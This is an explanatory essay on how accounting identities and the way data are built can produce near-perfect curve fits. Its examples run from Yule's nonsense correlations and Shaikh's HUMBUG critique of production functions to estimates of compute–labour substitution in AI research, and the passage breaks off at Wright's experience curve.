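# Curve fits that come from how the data were built: accounting identities in AI trend forecasting

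## What an accounting identity is and how it can produce a fitted curve

An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition, so no observation can refute it. For example, spending equals price times quantity. If a shop sells 40 loaves at £2 each, its customers have spent £80, and a ledger with any other total contains a mistake. By contrast, sales data could refute the claim that customers buy twice as many loaves when the price halves.

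Identities matter in forecasting because forecasters often look for regularities by plotting one series against another and fitting a curve. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) do this with the amount of computation used to train models, the cost of that computation, and the models' test scores. A close fit sometimes reveals something about how the world works. In other cases, an identity or some other feature of how the data were built makes a close fit certain or nearly certain. Statisticians have written about versions of this problem since the 1890s.

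Most of these fits are either exponential trends or power laws. An exponential trend grows by a constant factor per unit of time. The series 5, 10, 20, 40 doubles every year, and its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line because each year adds the same amount, log 2. A power law is a relation y = k·x^b, with k and b constant. If y = 3x², then x-values of 1, 2 and 4 give y-values of 3, 12 and 48, so doubling x multiplies y by four. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + b·log x, which is a straight line of slope b when both axes are logarithmic. Any two points on the line give the slope, which here is log(48/3) ÷ log(4/1) = 2. With a slope of 0.5, x would have to grow a hundredfold for y to grow tenfold.

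R² is the usual measure of how closely the points lie to a line. It is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 minus the ratio of two sums. The first sum adds the squared vertical distances of the points from the line, and the second adds the squared distances of the y-values from their average. For the three points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), the best line has slope 0.5, the two sums are 1.5 and 2, and R² is 0.25. When there is only one explanatory variable, R² is the square of the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0.5 in this example. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line, regardless of the reason.

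### A worked case

If each year a product's price falls 30% and the quantity sold triples, spending on it grows by a factor of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 a year.

| Year | Price | Quantity | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| 2 | 49 | 9 | 441 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 27 | 926.1 |
| 4 | 24.01 | 81 | 1,944.81 |

An analyst who leaves out the year column and plots quantity against spending on logarithmic axes finds a straight line with an R² of 1. Its slope is log 3 ÷ log 2.1, or 1.48, so quantity "scales" as spending to the power 1.48. Plotting price against spending also gives a straight line with an R² of 1, with slope log 0.7 ÷ log 2.1, or −0.48. Because spending is price times quantity, the two fitted slopes always add up to one, even when the data are noisy.

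The table is equally compatible with two explanations of the falling price. In one, producers learn from each unit they make, so sales drive the price down. If these numbers measured the effect of spending on price, a buyer who doubled the budget overnight would lower the price by 28% and get 2.8 times as much. In the other explanation, engineers cut the price by 30% a year regardless of sales, and the doubled budget would buy exactly twice as much at an unchanged price. Economists call a parameter identified when different values would predict different observations, so that the data can determine its value. The effect of spending on price is not identified here, and further years of the same steady growth would not help.

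The reason is general. Let x = exp(at) and y = exp(bt), where t is time and a and b are growth rates. The first equation gives t = (ln x)/a. Putting that into the second eliminates time:

y = exp(b·(ln x)/a) = x^(b/a).

Any two exponential trends over the same years therefore form an exact power law whose exponent is the ratio of their growth rates, provided a is not zero. Starting levels other than 1 change only the constant in front. The derivation holds even if x and y are unrelated, such as one firm's sales and the number of bacteria in a laboratory flask. Devendra Sahal later eliminated time in the same way to connect two standard descriptions of falling production costs.

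The exponent contains less information than the two growth rates that determine it. Halving both rates leaves it at 1.48, but changing only one alters it. If quantity doubled each year while the price kept falling by 30%, spending would grow 1.4-fold and the exponent would rise to 2.06. A stable causal law linking spending to quantity should keep the same exponent when growth speeds up or slows down, whereas an exponent that only reflects a ratio of growth rates will change whenever that ratio does. An observer can look for this difference, but only once the growth rates change.

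Noise in real series weakens the effect surprisingly little. Suppose two unrelated series grow for ten years at the table's rates for spending and quantity, and each yearly figure has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 in its natural logarithm, so that errors of a third in either direction are common. The expected R² is still about 0.97, because the trends spread the points across several orders of magnitude over the ten years, far more than the errors do.

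### Five routes to such a fit

The way data are built can produce a good fit through five routes: imputed data, a shared component, an identity whose shares or ratios stay stable, a shared time trend, and a measuring scale that imposes the shape. The worked case combines a shared component with a shared time trend, since spending contains quantity as a factor and both grow steadily. The routes differ in how much of the fit depends on facts about the world, and that part is the fit's empirical content.

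Imputed values guarantee the fit because they are calculated from another series by a formula, not measured independently. For example, a database might list the training computation of 100 AI models but have invoices for only 20 of them. Suppose the compiler fills in the other 80 costs by multiplying each model's computation by one standard price. Plotted against computation on logarithmic axes, those 80 costs will have a slope and an R² of exactly 1, even if the true costs were very different. Only the 20 invoices are evidence of how cost varies with computation. If the compiler used a different price for each year, the points would scatter a little and look more like measurements, but the 80 costs would still come from the formula.

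A shared component is a quantity used to calculate both variables, which guarantees some association between them but doesn't determine its strength. For example, a firm's wage bill is its headcount times its average wage, so log wage bill = log headcount + log wage. If wages are unrelated to headcount, the slope of log wage bill on log headcount is 1, and R² equals the variance of log headcount divided by the sum of the variances of log headcount and log wage. Among firms spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 employees, with average wages spread over a threefold range, R² is about 0.98. It is this high because the firms differ far more in size than in pay. A slope of 1.1 would also be informative, because it would mean that larger firms pay more. However, a plot of wages against headcount is a better way to learn this, because the identity doesn't contribute to that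 relation.

An accounting identity can also produce a fitted curve when shares are stable. A company's total cost is the sum of its parts, which alone implies no particular curve for any part. But if electricity makes up 20% of the total every year, the electricity bill is proportional to total cost, and plotting one against the other on log-log axes gives a line with a slope of 1 and no scatter. The constant share is a fact about the world, perhaps an interesting one, but the fitted curve only restates it. The same is true when a ratio, rather than a share, stays constant.

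In a shared time trend, two series grow or decline exponentially over the same years, so each looks like a power of the other. The power law follows from the algebra above, but the two steady rates are facts about the world. Many things do not grow exponentially for a decade, so a forecaster who finds two that do has learned two growth rates. The data provide no evidence that changing one series would change the other.

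The measuring scale is the least obvious of the five. Suppose a student scores 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 out of 100 on the same examination in five successive years. Measured in marks, the student's progress is slowing. An examiner who prefers a scale with no maximum may apply a link function, an assumed curve that converts test scores into units of underlying ability. A common choice is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of marks gained to marks lost. The five results then become approximately 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which lie on a straight line. If the examiner reports the odds without taking the logarithm, the same results grow about 2.7-fold a year, which is an exponential trend.

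The scale guarantees the fit if the examiner chose it to straighten this particular series, because any series that keeps rising becomes a straight line under some transformation. If the examiner chose log-odds beforehand and for other reasons, the line is straight only because the marks rose in the pattern that log-odds straightens. Even then, the straight line depends on the scale as well as the marks, so someone who accepts the marks but rejects the scale has no reason to believe in it.

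### Early warnings in statistics

The shared component was the first of these routes to get a name. In 1897 Karl Pearson, a founder of mathematical statistics, wrote that when a researcher divides two measurements by the same third measurement and then correlates the ratios, part of the correlation is "solely due to his arithmetic" (quoted in Brett 2004). Pearson called this part spurious correlation.

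G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates the result with bones. If you measure three bones of the human skeleton, group the measurements in threes at random, and divide two of the measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will correlate, probably at close to 0.5, even though the bones were grouped by chance. The logarithms of the ratios X/Z and Y/Z are log X − log Z and log Y − log Z, which share the term log Z. If log X, log Y and log Z are independent and have the same variance s², each log ratio has variance 2s², and the covariance of the two is s², which comes from log Z. Their correlation is therefore s²/(2s²) = 0.5. The correlation is higher if log Z varies more than log X and log Y, and reaches 0.9 when log Z has three times their standard deviation.

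Brett also discusses plotting a ratio against its own denominator, X/Y against Y, and says that scientific papers commonly analyse variables that are not independent in this way. If X and Y are independent, the same algebra gives a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, and a correlation of −0.71 if they also have equal spread. Anyone who divides a total by a number of units and plots the result against that number should expect a downward slope before looking at the data.

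The textbook adds that correlations between ratios need not be misleading, a caveat that later critics of such fits have sometimes overlooked. If the causes act on the ratios, and the ratios are uncorrelated, then the absolute measurements acquire a spurious correlation because both ratios are multiplied by the same Z. Suppose families decide how much to spend per head on food and on travel, and the two decisions are unrelated. Total food and travel spending will still correlate across families because some families are larger, and dividing by family size removes that correlation. Whether to trust the ratios or the absolute measurements depends on how the causes work, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.

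Time series raised a separate difficulty. Yule (1926), in his presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, first compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the standardised death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.9512. By the ordinary test, the odds against chance producing such a figure from 46 unrelated pairs were many millions to one. Yule imagined that an enthusiast might attribute both declines to the spread of scientific thinking, but he dismissed the idea as nonsense.

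He was also dissatisfied with the usual explanation, that such correlations reflect the common influence of time. "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor", he wrote. He argued instead that the ordinary test assumes independent observations, and successive years are not independent. He pictured two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other, with a cycle lasting centuries. Their correlation is zero over a whole cycle, but close to +1 or −1 over a few decades, when each wave is nearly a straight line, rising or falling. However many years a short record contains, it is therefore in effect one observation of two slopes.

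Yule tested the idea by drawing playing cards. This was an early example of what is now called a null model, a simulation that builds the data in the same way but leaves out the supposed relation. He made three kinds of series from the draws and, for each kind, calculated 600 correlations between unrelated stretches of ten observations. The first kind was the draws themselves. The second was their running total, now called a random walk. He later repeated the test for this second kind with numbered counters drawn from a bag, to make the stretches fully independent, and the counts below come from that repeat. The third kind was a running total of yearly changes, each made to resemble the one before it.

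| Kind of series | Correlations beyond ±0.8 | Correlations beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 4 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| Random walks | 71 of 600 | 16 of 600 |
| Running totals with persistent changes | 349 of 600 | 220 of 600 |

When growth tends to persist from one year to the next, unrelated series normally show near-perfect correlations. Yule called his answer tentative and noted that the death rate did not look like a pure example of a series of this kind. He also stressed that such series need not have a lasting trend, since they correlate with time over short stretches but not in the long run. For a forecaster this is worse than an ordinary shared trend, because the correlation may disappear once the record extends into the forecast period.

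Economists went on fitting such regressions for another half-century. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The standard significance test should find a false relation 5% of the time, but it found one in about three-quarters of the runs. The standard errors were too small by a factor of 5.6, so a slope would need a test statistic of 11.2, rather than the customary 2, to count as significant. With five unrelated explanatory walks, the rate of false findings rose to 96%. Adding independent noise to every series lowered the rate for a single explanatory walk only to 64%.

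Giles (2015), in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*, writes that a larger sample only makes this problem worse, and credits the underlying theory to work Peter Phillips published in 1986. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces the same line of work from Yule's simulations to Phillips. For independent draws, a chance correlation shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, but for some wandering series it seems never to settle on any value.

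Granger and Newbold told readers to look for a high R² together with a low Durbin–Watson statistic as a sign of a spurious regression. This statistic, d, is the sum of squared changes from one residual to the next, divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is near 2 when the errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error resembles the one before, as happens when a fitted line stays above the data for years and then below them for years. Estima, a maker of econometric software, attributes to Granger and Newbold the popular rule that a regression is suspect if its R² is greater than d. The 1974 paper does not state the rule in those words. An R² above d is good reason for suspicion, but the paper's simulations show that a spurious regression can easily have an R² below d. With one explanatory random walk, the average R², corrected for the number of variables, was 0.26 and the average d was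 0.32. R² was also below d on average with two to five variables.

Granger and Newbold recommended fitting the relation in both levels and changes, and interpreting the two results together. Their test worked roughly as it should on changes in random walks, giving false findings 8% of the time with one explanatory variable. They cited a regression of British consumption on autonomous expenditure and the money stock for 1947 to 1962. It had a corrected R² of 0.99 and a Durbin-Watson statistic (d) of 0.59 in levels, but an R² of −0.03 in changes. Strongly trending series show the same drop in fit. A chapter from Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* regresses attendance at American League baseball games on American income per head and obtains an R² of 0.939, but the R² between yearly changes in the two series is 0.005.

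A relation that fails in yearly changes may still hold in levels, because yearly changes are small and noisy and may not show a slow effect. Granger and Newbold themselves denied that differencing was a "universal sure-fire solution". In the worked case above, log spending and log quantity each rise by a constant amount every year, so their changes have no variation and a regression on them can't estimate a slope, although the regression on levels had an R² of 1.

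## Production functions that fit almost any data, 1928 to 2026

The longest argument over fits that come from an identity concerns production functions, formulas for the output that given amounts of labour and capital can produce. In 1928 Charles Cobb, a mathematician, and Paul Douglas, an economist, published estimates of the form that now carries their names:

Q = A·L^a·K^b

Here Q is the physical volume of output, L the number of workers, K the stock of machines and buildings, and A the level of technology. The formula is a power law in L and K. With a = 0.75, hiring 10% more workers raises output by about 7.4%.

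Over the following decades, economists fitted the formula to many countries and industries and kept finding that the fit was close, that the exponents a and b added up to about one, and that a was close to the share of wages in total income. Exponents that add up to one mean that doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. The match with the wage share seemed more remarkable, because a regression on quantities appeared to have predicted how income is divided. In a competitive market, a firm should keep hiring until the last worker adds just enough output to cover the wage. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the last worker adds a·Q/L. If that is the wage, all L workers together receive a·Q, so their share of income is a.

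Felipe and McCombie write in *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique* (2013) that Douglas concluded the match confirmed the competitive theory of wages and disproved the Marxian one. They also quote Robert Solow, the growth theorist, as saying that nobody would still be discussing these functions if Douglas had found a labour share of 25% and a capital share of 75% instead of the reverse. The fit mattered this much because the theory behind it was weak. Franklin Fisher, who did much of the work on aggregation, found that the production functions of many firms add up to one national function only under conditions that real economies don't meet, but economists who kept using the national function replied that it worked.

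### From the national accounts to Cobb-Douglas

By the 1950s, several economists suspected that the Cobb-Douglas production function fit the data for the wrong reason. Felipe, McCombie and colleagues (2021), in *Production Function Estimation*, trace the objection to a 1957 article by Henry Phelps Brown, and note that Herbert Simon thought it important enough to mention in his Nobel lecture. The best-known proof is in Anwar Shaikh's *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, which he published as a short note in 1974 and expanded in 1980 under the subtitle "Humbug II".

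The proof starts from the national accounts, where the value of output equals wages plus profits by definition:

Q = w·L + r·K

The average wage is w, and r is the rate of profit, meaning total profits divided by the value of the capital stock. Dividing by L gives q = w + r·k, where q is output per worker and k is capital per worker. Let s be the share of profits in output, r·k/q, and write g(x) for the growth rate of x. The growth rate of a sum is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their shares, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Therefore

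g(q) = (1 − s)·g(w) + s·g(r) + s·g(k)

This is still an identity, true of any economy. Now suppose that s stays constant, for whatever reason. Growth rates are changes in logarithms, so adding them up over time (integrating) gives

ln q = constant + (1 − s)·ln w + s·ln r + s·ln k

Taking exponentials and multiplying by L turns this into

Q = B·K^s·L^(1−s), where B = c·w^(1−s)·r^s

and c is a constant. The result is a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns to scale and exponents equal to the income shares. The only fact about the world that went into it is the constant profit share.

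B replaces the technology term A, but it is a weighted average of the wage rate and the profit rate. Suppose each worker produces 100, of which 65 goes to wages and 35 to profits on 350 of capital, so the profit rate is 10%. The next year, a recession cuts output per worker to 80 while capital per worker rises to 385, and the shares don't change. The wage is then 52 and the profit rate 7.27%. The growth in capital multiplies output per worker by 1.1^0.35, or 1.034, and the change in B multiplies it by 0.8^0.65 × 0.727^0.35, or 0.774. The product is 0.80, exactly the ratio of the new output per worker to the old. An economist who interpreted B as technology would conclude that technology got 23% worse that year.

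In his influential 1957 paper on technical change, Solow calculated technical progress as g(q) − s·g(k), which by the identity equals (1 − s)·g(w) + s·g(r). He derived his formula by assuming constant returns and pay equal to marginal product. If both assumptions hold, the result does measure technology. But the calculation would give the same number if both were false, so it can't support them.

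Solow then divided output per worker by his technology series and plotted the result against capital per worker. For the United States from 1909 to 1942, a Cobb-Douglas curve fitted these points with an exponent of 0.353 and an R² of 0.9992. Shaikh obtained almost the same curve without a regression. By the algebra, the exponent should equal the average profit share, which was 0.35 in Solow's data, and the first year's figures determine the constant.

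### The HUMBUG economy

Shaikh made up production data to show how little the real data mattered. He kept the real American profit shares for 1909 to 1947 but replaced output and capital per worker with numbers that spell HUMBUG when plotted against each other. In the made-up data, output per worker jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 with no pattern an engineer would recognise.

He then followed Solow's procedure. He calculated the yearly growth of the technology term, chained the growth rates into a series starting at 1, divided output per worker by it, and regressed the logarithm of the result on the logarithm of capital per worker. The slope was 0.34, equal to the average profit share, and R² was 0.993. The constant was −0.453, close to the −0.459 he had derived algebraically.

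If technology grows at g(q) − s·g(k), where s is the profit share, then output divided by technology grows at s·g(k). Output has cancelled out, apart from its starting value. The adjusted series in Shaikh's table climbs almost smoothly from 0.80 to 0.97, while the output it is meant to describe swings up and down. A regression of this series on capital can therefore only recover the profit share, and R² measures how steady that share was.

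### Solow's reply and the time term

Solow replied in the same journal in 1974. He wrote that he had intended all along to "yield an exact Cobb-Douglas and tuck everything else into the shift factor", where the shift factor is the technology term. Felipe and McCombie read this as a concession that the 1957 procedure was a tautology. Solow also accepted that the HUMBUG data look like the product of a nearly Cobb-Douglas economy with deteriorating technology, provided that one insists on interpreting them through a production function and assuming that inputs are paid their marginal products.

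His third point was an experiment. A production function works, in Solow's sense, if it fits data on inputs and output without any help from the income shares, and if the fitted exponents then turn out to match those shares. With Samuel L. Myers he ran such a regression on the HUMBUG data:

ln q = a₀ + a₁·t + b·ln k

The technology term was now a straight line in time, a₀ + a₁·t, and the equation did not include the profit share. The fit was very poor and the coefficient on capital was negative. Solow concluded that production functions fit real data but not nonsense data, as they should.

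Shaikh disputed all three points in "Humbug II". He argued that if Solow had known in 1957 that the curve must be Cobb-Douglas, Solow had no reason to call the fit "remarkably tight" or to run a regression confirming diminishing returns. He also argued that Solow could not hold both that the HUMBUG economy looks neoclassical and that it doesn't. On the experiment, he replied that economic theory doesn't require technology to follow a straight line. He fitted a more flexible function of time to a two-year moving average of the HUMBUG technology term and obtained an R² of 0.82. Combined with the earlier regression, this gave him a complete Cobb-Douglas description of the data.

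That function had 16 parameters for 38 data points, and adjusting for them lowers R² to 0.68. A curve that flexible would fit many series, so Shaikh's success with it is weak evidence of anything. It does show that the disagreement was about the regression's time term. Constant shares guarantee a Cobb-Douglas relation that includes the exact series B, but whether a regression finds that relation depends on how closely its time term matches B.

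The size of the error follows from a standard formula for omitted variables, which Felipe and colleagues apply to this case. When a straight line replaces ln B, and shares are constant, the estimated coefficient on capital is

s + Cov(k*, B*) ÷ Var(k*)

where k* and B* are the deviations of ln k and ln B from their own straight-line trends. Capital per worker usually grows smoothly, so Var(k*) is small and modest swings in wages and profits can do great damage. If B* has a standard deviation of 3% and k* one of 2%, and their correlation is −0.5, the second term is −0.75, and a profit share of 0.35 appears as an exponent of −0.40. Solow and Myers's negative coefficient therefore needs no explanation in terms of technology.

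Real data do not reliably pass the test either, so Solow's contrast between nonsense data that fail and real data that succeed does not hold. When Felipe and colleagues ran the straight-line version separately for each of 473 American manufacturing industries, most of the results were very poor, with exponents below zero or above one. A close fit with a simple trend still has some empirical content, because it requires steady income shares and a steadily growing average of wage and profit rates. But these are facts about incomes, not about how firms turn labour and machines into goods.

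### Simulated economies

Fisher had reached a similar conclusion in 1971, to his own surprise. He simulated economies of two, four or eight firms over 20 periods. Each firm had its own Cobb-Douglas function and its own type of machine, and he deliberately broke the conditions under which the firms add up to one national function. A national Cobb-Douglas function still explained wages well whenever labour's share was roughly constant. Fisher inferred that the constant share makes the function fit, not the other way round.

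Fredholm (2009), in *Production Functions Behaving Badly*, rebuilt all 990 of Fisher's experiments. The correlation coefficient of the national function exceeded 0.90 in 98% of them and 0.99 in 85%. It still exceeded 0.90 in 95% of the 96 runs in which the shift term B did not follow a steady trend. Fredholm also checked for the spurious regressions that Granger and Newbold described, and found a risk of them in only 5.2% of the runs.

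Every firm in these economies had a Cobb-Douglas function, so they are not a clean null model. Felipe and McCombie describe a better one from Shaikh. He generated data from a growth model by Richard Goodwin in which each machine needs a fixed number of workers, so firms can't substitute capital for labour. Income shares in the model are stable, and the Cobb-Douglas function fits the data well, but its exponents wrongly imply that substitution is easy.

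Jesus Felipe and Carsten Holz asked in 2001 which condition matters more, steady shares or a steady trend in B. They used a Monte Carlo study, which runs the same regression on many randomly generated data sets. Their main result, as quoted by Fredholm, is that the Cobb-Douglas form still fits when income shares vary fairly widely, but often fails when the growth rates of wages and profits vary. This agrees with the formula above, where B causes the poor fit. Felipe and Holz also remarked that finding a version that works takes "a dose of patience in front of the computer", and they ruled out spurious regression as the explanation of the near-perfect fits.

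In 2005 Shaikh showed how to construct a suitable time term without trial and error. He built the term from the weighted growth of wages and profits, and proved in his "Perfect Fit Theorem" that, if labour's share is stable, a regression containing it will always fit perfectly and give exponents equal to the shares. A researcher could do this on purpose, but the practical danger is approximating it unknowingly, by trying one time term after another and keeping the one that gives sensible exponents.

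### Money values and physical quantities

In articles from 2006 and 2010, the economist Jonathan Temple granted that the critique had some force but argued that it depends on special assumptions and so works only "part time". Felipe and McCombie replied that it works "full time", because output equals wages plus profits in every data set, whether or not their shares are constant. They argued that a patient researcher can always find a formula that approximates this identity, using a more flexible production function if the shares change.

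Temple's phrase is fair if the question is whether a particular regression must fit. The assumptions of constant shares and a steady trend can both fail, and the results for the 473 industries show that they often do. But a regression doesn't become evidence about technology just because it fails to approximate the identity. Felipe and McCombie have the better argument about how to interpret a good fit.

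Felipe and McCombie also answer a more common objection, that the identity and the production function describe the same point. On this view, each firm chooses the combination of labour and machines at which its cost line just touches its production curve. The two equations agree at that point, so their agreement is no reason to doubt that the curve exists. Felipe and McCombie call this begging the question, because it assumes that the national production function exists, which the regression was supposed to establish. The textbook diagram measures output as a number of identical items, but the national accounts add up chairs, computers and aircraft, each multiplied by its price in some base year, so the total is not a physical quantity.

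Felipe and colleagues acknowledge that the critique does not apply when outputs and inputs are measured in physical units. Suppose a researcher has the number of identical widgets produced, the number of workers, the number of identical machines and the kilowatts of electricity used. No accounting identity links these figures, since widgets are not the sum of workers and machines, so a regression could recover the true technology, subject to the usual statistical problems. Felipe and colleagues doubt that such data exist for much of manufacturing, where someone would have to count the capital of, say, an oil refinery in physical units.

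A thought experiment in their paper shows how far money values can mislead. In the production function measured in physical units, labour has an exponent of 0.25 and capital 0.75. Every firm pays the same wage, earns a profit rate of 10% and sets its price a third above its labour cost per item. The money value of output is then 1.33 times the wage bill, so labour's share of income is 0.75 at every firm. Accountants value capital as profits divided by 10%, which also depends only on the wage bill, so neither money value reflects the number of machines. A regression on the money values gives labour 0.75 and capital 0.25, the reverse of the physical exponents.

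Since the 1940s, researchers have worried that firms which become more productive also hire more workers, which biases the estimated exponents, and they have developed increasingly elaborate methods to remove the bias. In the same paper, Felipe and colleagues compared ordinary least squares, which suffers from this bias, with four methods that could in principle deal with it. They applied all five to the 473 industries pooled over 54 years, first in the standard form and then with the wage rate and profit rate as extra variables. In these data, labour's average share of income was 0.41 and capital's was 0.59.

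| Method | Labour, standard | Capital, standard | Labour, rates added | Capital, rates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Separate constant for each industry | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Instrumental variables | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Generalised method of moments | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Levinsohn–Petrin | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

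In the standard form, the estimates depend heavily on the method. When the regression includes the two rates, most of the exponents are close to the income shares, and R² is at least 0.995 wherever the method yields one. Felipe and colleagues conclude that what econometricians have treated as bias comes from leaving the two rates out. The results with the rates included were almost guaranteed, because those regressions are the identity in logarithms. They therefore don't test anything, but they do show that nothing is left over for technology to explain.

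### The critique turned on Shaikh

Shaikh's own work has since met the same objection. In his book *Capitalism: Competition, Conflict, Crises* he tested the labour theory of value, the doctrine of Ricardo and Marx that prices are proportional to the labour needed to make things. He compared gross sales with the labour embodied in each sector's output, across sectors of the American economy, and found an extremely close relation.

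Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, works through how Shaikh calculated the labour in each sector. Hours of work differ in skill, so Shaikh multiplied each sector's employment by its average wage relative to the national average. A sector's average wage is its wage bill divided by its employment, so employment cancels, leaving the wage bill divided by the national average wage, which is the same for every sector. Shaikh then divided by the sector's sales, added the wage costs of its suppliers, their suppliers and so on, and multiplied by sales again to get a total. Sales therefore enter both variables in the comparison, which makes them a shared component in the sense of the previous section.

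Sabatino reproduced the result and then applied the method to three meaningless data sets. For the first, Sabatino shuffled the real figures for sales, value added and pay among sectors, so that workers in amusements and gambling earned $1.4 million a year on average and federal employees about $3,000. The second consisted of random numbers. For the third, Sabatino spelled out HUMBUG across the official table of purchases between sectors by filling cells with the number 11,111,111,111. All three data sets obeyed the accounting identities, as a null model should, and all three appeared to confirm the labour theory of value.

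A sector's sales equal its total labour cost, suppliers included, times one plus the ratio of profits to wages along the whole supply chain. Sales and labour costs must therefore move together if that ratio is small or similar in every sector. In Sabatino's comparison of the four data sets, the fit tends to loosen as labour's share varies more between sectors. The HUMBUG table is an exception, probably because its letters multiply some sectors' sales about a million-fold. Differences that large outweigh any variation in shares, as headcount outweighed pay in the earlier example of wage bills. Four data sets with one exception are weak evidence, but the algebra doesn't depend on them. Shaikh's finding therefore shows just that the ratio of profits to wages, traced through suppliers, varies only moderately across American sectors.

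### Compute and labour in AI research

Forecasters have recently begun to use production functions to predict AI progress. If AI systems do the work of AI researchers, the supply of research labour could grow very fast while the supply of chips does not. Whether progress then speeds up or stalls depends partly on how well labour can replace the computation used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate this from the records of AI companies.

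They assume that research effort is a function of research compute C and staff H with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = (γ·C^ρ + (1 − γ)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can keep raising research effort with a fixed stock of chips. Below 1 they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on effort. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. A firm that minimises its costs will choose its inputs so that

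ln(C/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The slope of compute per employee on relative prices is therefore σ. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which useful experiments must be nearly as large as the firm's biggest models. It adds the term (1 − σ)·ln T to the right-hand side, where T is the compute used to train models.

The two versions give opposite results. With 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, the basic version gives σ = 2.58 with an R² of 0.857, so labour substitutes easily for compute. The version with large experiments gives σ = −0.10 with an R² of 0.982. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that compute and labour are useful only in fixed proportions.

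The problem with these regressions comes from how Whitfill and Wu built the data series. Shaikh's identity does not apply directly, because their regressions contain no measure of output for wages and profits to add up to, and because they measure compute in operations and labour in people, which are physical quantities.

Nobody outside the companies has a record of research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it as one third of training compute for every firm and year. The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They took training compute from the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models and repeated the previous year's figure when a firm released no major model. Because ln(T/3), where T is training compute, equals ln T minus a constant, the basic regression in effect describes training compute per employee.

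In the version with large experiments, the left-hand side becomes ln T − ln 3 − ln H. Because ln T is also an explanatory variable on the right, an R² near one was to be expected. Subtracting ln T from the left changes only the coefficient on ln T, so the regression gives the same σ as one with −ln H alone on the left. The estimate of −0.10 therefore measures how headcount moved with relative prices, with training compute held fixed. Whitfill and Wu recognize part of the problem, noting that a constant ratio of one third assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio did change.

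Wages add a smaller shared component, headcount. In about half of the observations (DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018), the wage is total spending on staff divided by headcount. Compute per employee is also divided by headcount, so an error in headcount moves both variables in the same direction and pushes the estimated slope towards 1. The other wages come mostly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

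A more serious weakness of the basic estimate is that relative prices and compute use share a time trend. Over these years, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms trained much larger models. If wages rose 40% a year relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee grew 2.4-fold a year, the regression would return a σ of 2.6 even if firms had scaled up because larger models worked better, regardless of prices. Whitfill and Wu say that growth in firms' training compute explains much of the variation. They also used local wages as an instrument, meant to isolate changes in relative prices that come from outside the firm, and estimated σ at 2.77. If local wages also rose steadily, the instrument does not remove the shared trend.

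Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks suggest that their estimate of σ is fragile. Using only the years from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values on either side of 1. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the main result, but an estimate below 1 implies that the inputs are complements, while the main estimate implies that they are substitutes. On this evidence, their data do not identify σ. Whitfill and Wu themselves urge caution and plan randomised trials, which could break the link between prices and time.

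*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their range, "from Leontief to substitutes", where Leontief means fixed proportions. It takes its baseline σ of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, and varies σ between 0 and 0.83, which excludes substitutes. According to the same paper, calibrated models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of substitution between capital and labour in whole economies. Those estimates draw on far more data than four companies can provide. But Felipe and colleagues extend their objection to functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, so any of the estimates that came from fitting such a function to money values may describe the national accounts rather than the technology.

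## Experience curves and the shared time trend, 1936 to 2026

The shared time trend that weakens Whitfill and Wu's estimate is a much older problem in forecasts of production costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, published a paper on what determines the cost of aeroplanes. As Phenomenal World (2023) describes it, he plotted the labour cost of a given model against the cumulative number of planes built, using logarithmic axes, and drew a straight line. Each doubling of the cumulative number cut labour cost by about 20%. The line is a power law:

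y = B·x^(−w)

Here y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production and B is a constant. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, then 2^(−w) = 0.8, so w is about 0.32. Economists call the relation an experience curve or Wright's law, and the percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate.

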